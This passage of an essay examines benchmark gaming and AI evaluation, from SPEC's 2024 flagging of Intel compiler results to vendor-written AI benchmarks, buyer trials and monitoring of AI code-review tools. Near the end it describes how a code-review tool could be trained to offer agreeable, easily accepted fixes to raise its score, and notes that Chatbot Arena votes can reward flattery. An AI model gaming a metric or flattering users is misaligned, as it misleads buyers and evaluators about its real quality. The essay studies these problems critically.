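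In February 2024 SPEC ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler had been doing this with one program, which converts documents between formats. The notice, reprinted in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), says the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with narrow applicability. ServeTheHome later raised its count to over 2,500 results, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* gives more than 2,600. Despite that headline, SPEC kept the results in its database for historical reference, attached a note to each one, and refused to publish new results that used the optimisation.

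The effect on the overall score was modest. The affected program was one of ten in the integer tests, and SPEC combines the ten with a geometric mean, so making one program *r* times as fast multiplies the overall score by *r* to the power of 1/10. A 50% speed-up adds about 4% to the score, and doubling the speed adds about 7%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* also estimates a gain of less than 10%. It compares an HPE server that used the optimisation with a Dell server that had a slightly faster Intel chip and a newer compiler that lacked the optimisation. The Dell scored higher on nine of the ten programs but clearly lower on the affected one.

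A buyer choosing between two Intel servers probably lost little, as long as both results came from the same compiler. Comparisons with AMD were more likely to mislead, because ServeTheHome found no AMD results with the note. A few per cent could reverse the order of two close rivals. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* notes that purchasing companies rely heavily on benchmarks, but there is no public record of a purchase that the optimisation changed.

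The penalty also came late. Intel had already dropped the optimisation from the compiler that vendors used for its next generation of chips, so the flagged results had already served most of their purpose as advertising. SPEC did not say in its notice whether Intel meant to mislead anyone. A reader of ServeTheHome suggested that such tuning can happen by accident, because compiler makers run the same test programs before every release.

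SPEC's 2026 rules ban optimisations that count as "benchmark specials". An optimisation normally passes if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%. This threshold is clear but low. An optimisation that made a benchmark program 50% faster and an outside program 2% faster could pass, as long as it did not recognise the benchmark by name or rely on information available only from it. The rule stops preparation that helps only with the benchmark, but still allows some that raises the score far more than it raises quality.

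AI developers would find such a rule harder to follow, and testers would find it harder to enforce. SPEC can check an optimisation by inspecting the source code and comparing run times with it on and off. To check whether a set of practice questions helps a language model only on the benchmark, someone would have to train the model twice, with and without them, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. It would be easier to copy SPEC's requirement that customers can obtain everything used in a published result, which Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 would not have met.

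### New tests and old scores

Scores on a fixed test do not stay comparable over time. ServeTheHome's *The case for compilers* explains that SPEC scores for the same hardware tend to rise as a benchmark ages, because compiler developers learn to optimise for it within the rules. A processor tested late in the benchmark's life can therefore outscore an equally good one tested early.

Replacing the test removes this advantage but takes a lot of work. SPEC began work in 2020 on the successor to its 2017 benchmark and released it on 5 May 2026. Silber-Chaussumier reports that the committee considered 70 new programs and chose 38, offering up to $9,000 for each program it used, and that volunteers spent hundreds of hours on the selection. SPEC retired the old version on 17 November 2026, and anyone who publishes a new result from it after that must disclose that it is retired.

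Testers can connect the two sets of scores by running the same systems on both versions, but if preparation inflated the old scores, the conversion carries that inflation into all later comparisons. Suppose a group of AI models averages 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one, and preparation had raised the old scores by six points. The new test is then only four points harder, but a conversion based on the averages would add ten points to the new scores. Models built before the old test was published would avoid this problem, but they may be too weak to help, as GPT-2 was with GSM1k.

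### Companies that help write their own tests

Secrecy and strict rules are little use if the test favours the company that wrote it. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI companies gain authority by presenting their evaluations as if they were standards. A standard is a technical procedure that experts have agreed on, typically with the approval of a recognised body, and in other industries an evaluation checks whether a product meets one. AI companies often write the evaluation before anyone has agreed on what it should check, so they can pick tests that suit them. Abdu and Jacobs add that this gives AI engineers a say over subjects such as child safety and elections, in which others have more expertise.

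They also see it as a way to delay regulation. Their example is Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the science of testing AI immature and asked for money to develop it. His testimony may have helped delay regulation, but his claim that the science is immature is also plausible, given how many faults OpenAI found in two leading coding tests.

Their essay is about how companies and officials talk and does not measure how much company-written tests favour their makers. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *CODEREVIEWBENCH* that every vendor that publishes a benchmark for AI code-review tools comes first on its own. The tests may be biased, or vendors may not publish the ones they lose. Google's and xAI's models beat Anthropic's on Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, so the pattern is not universal.

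Industry involvement may do less harm when rivals write the test together, as they do at SPEC. Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia all sit on its processor committee, and each has a reason to object to a rule that favours another. SPEC has no independent auditor and relies on these members to review results before it publishes them. But the members named in SPEC (2026), its announcement of the new benchmark, are all companies that sell computing products. They have less reason to object to a test that makes all their products look better, so customers would need seats on the committee too.

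### Tests on the buyer's own work

A buyer can avoid many of these problems by testing products on its own tasks. This helps with construct validity, because the test consists of the work the product will do. It also gives vendors less reason for adversarial preparation, since few would tailor a model to one customer's private test unless the contract was very large.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Colorado that Ho and Martin helped to run. Some staff who handle benefit claims used a generative AI tool to help establish the facts. They liked it, and results looked better than in earlier years, but the tool saved no time compared with the control group. It may have made decisions more consistent between reviewers. An agency that relied on user feedback or a before-and-after comparison might have bought the tool for a time saving that did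 not exist.

Small trials can mislead. Suppose a buyer gives two products 100 tasks each, and they get 80 and 75 right. The standard error of the difference is about six points, so the five-point lead is weak evidence that the first product is better. With 1,000 tasks each and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about two points, but someone has to prepare and grade ten times as many tasks.

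Some vendors try to prevent testing altogether. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose draft contract for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school had the restriction removed at the last minute.

Buyers can also set themselves easy tests. The US Department of Homeland Security reported beating every target for a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo. The measures included the number of shipments examined and the system's uptime, but nothing on accuracy or false alarms. An official who chose the product and must report on it benefits from measures like these, as a vendor does from an easy benchmark.

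### Checking results after purchase

Monitoring catches problems that a test before purchase cannot, such as a change in the product or in the work people use it for. It also gives a buyer a reason to confirm that the installed version is the one it tested, as Virginia required its police to do.

Zhang and colleagues show how this can work for AI tools that review code. Every day their system collects the tools' suggestions from public GitHub records and checks whether programmers acted on them. It has evaluated more than 500,000 pull requests and reports results for 18 tools. It detected eight lasting changes in tools' scores, five of which matched updates vendors had announced.

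They also compared the results with a fixed test of 50 pull requests on which experts had listed the real problems. The two methods ranked 11 tools similarly by precision, the share of a tool's suggestions that were useful (rank correlation 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.94). The rankings did not agree when they also counted missed problems. More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, so nobody could tell whether the programmer had rejected the advice or never read it.

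A vendor could raise its score on Zhang and colleagues' measure by training its tool to suggest small, obvious corrections that programmers accept without much thought. The score would then measure how agreeable the advice was, much as Chatbot Arena's votes can reward flattery. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they call the measure naturally resistant to Goodhart's law. Their reason is that a vendor would have to change what programmers do on a large scale. Two of the researchers work for Greptile and Augment, companies that sell AI code-review tools.

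Monitoring can only count harm after it happens. This may be acceptable for poor code reviews but not for a model that could help someone build a weapon, so monitoring cannot replace tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

### What US law already supports

Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies do not need a new law to test and monitor the AI they buy. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and compare results with them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires plans for evaluating significant programmes, which could include important AI systems. Federal purchasing rules let agencies test a first sample before committing to a full order and inspect what contractors deliver, and they require contractors to keep evidence that their products meet the contract. Two White House budget office memos from April 2025 add testing before use and regular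 monitoring for high-impact AI, but a later administration could withdraw the memos more easily than it could undo a statute.

The argument shows what agencies may do more clearly than what they must do. The Evidence Act lets each agency decide which programmes are significant. In 2024, Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affected people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan did not mention AI. Under the 1993 act, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023, took 218, and set its 2025 goal at 215.

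Ho and colleagues therefore want evaluators who are independent of both the vendor and the office that runs the system, with money set aside to pay them. They also want lawmakers to consider barring enforcement of contract clauses that forbid testing AI that affects people's rights or safety. Evaluation staff are currently scarce. The Treasury employs over 100,000 people but has fewer than five working full-time on evaluation. A central team at the General Services Administration that had completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015 no longer exists.
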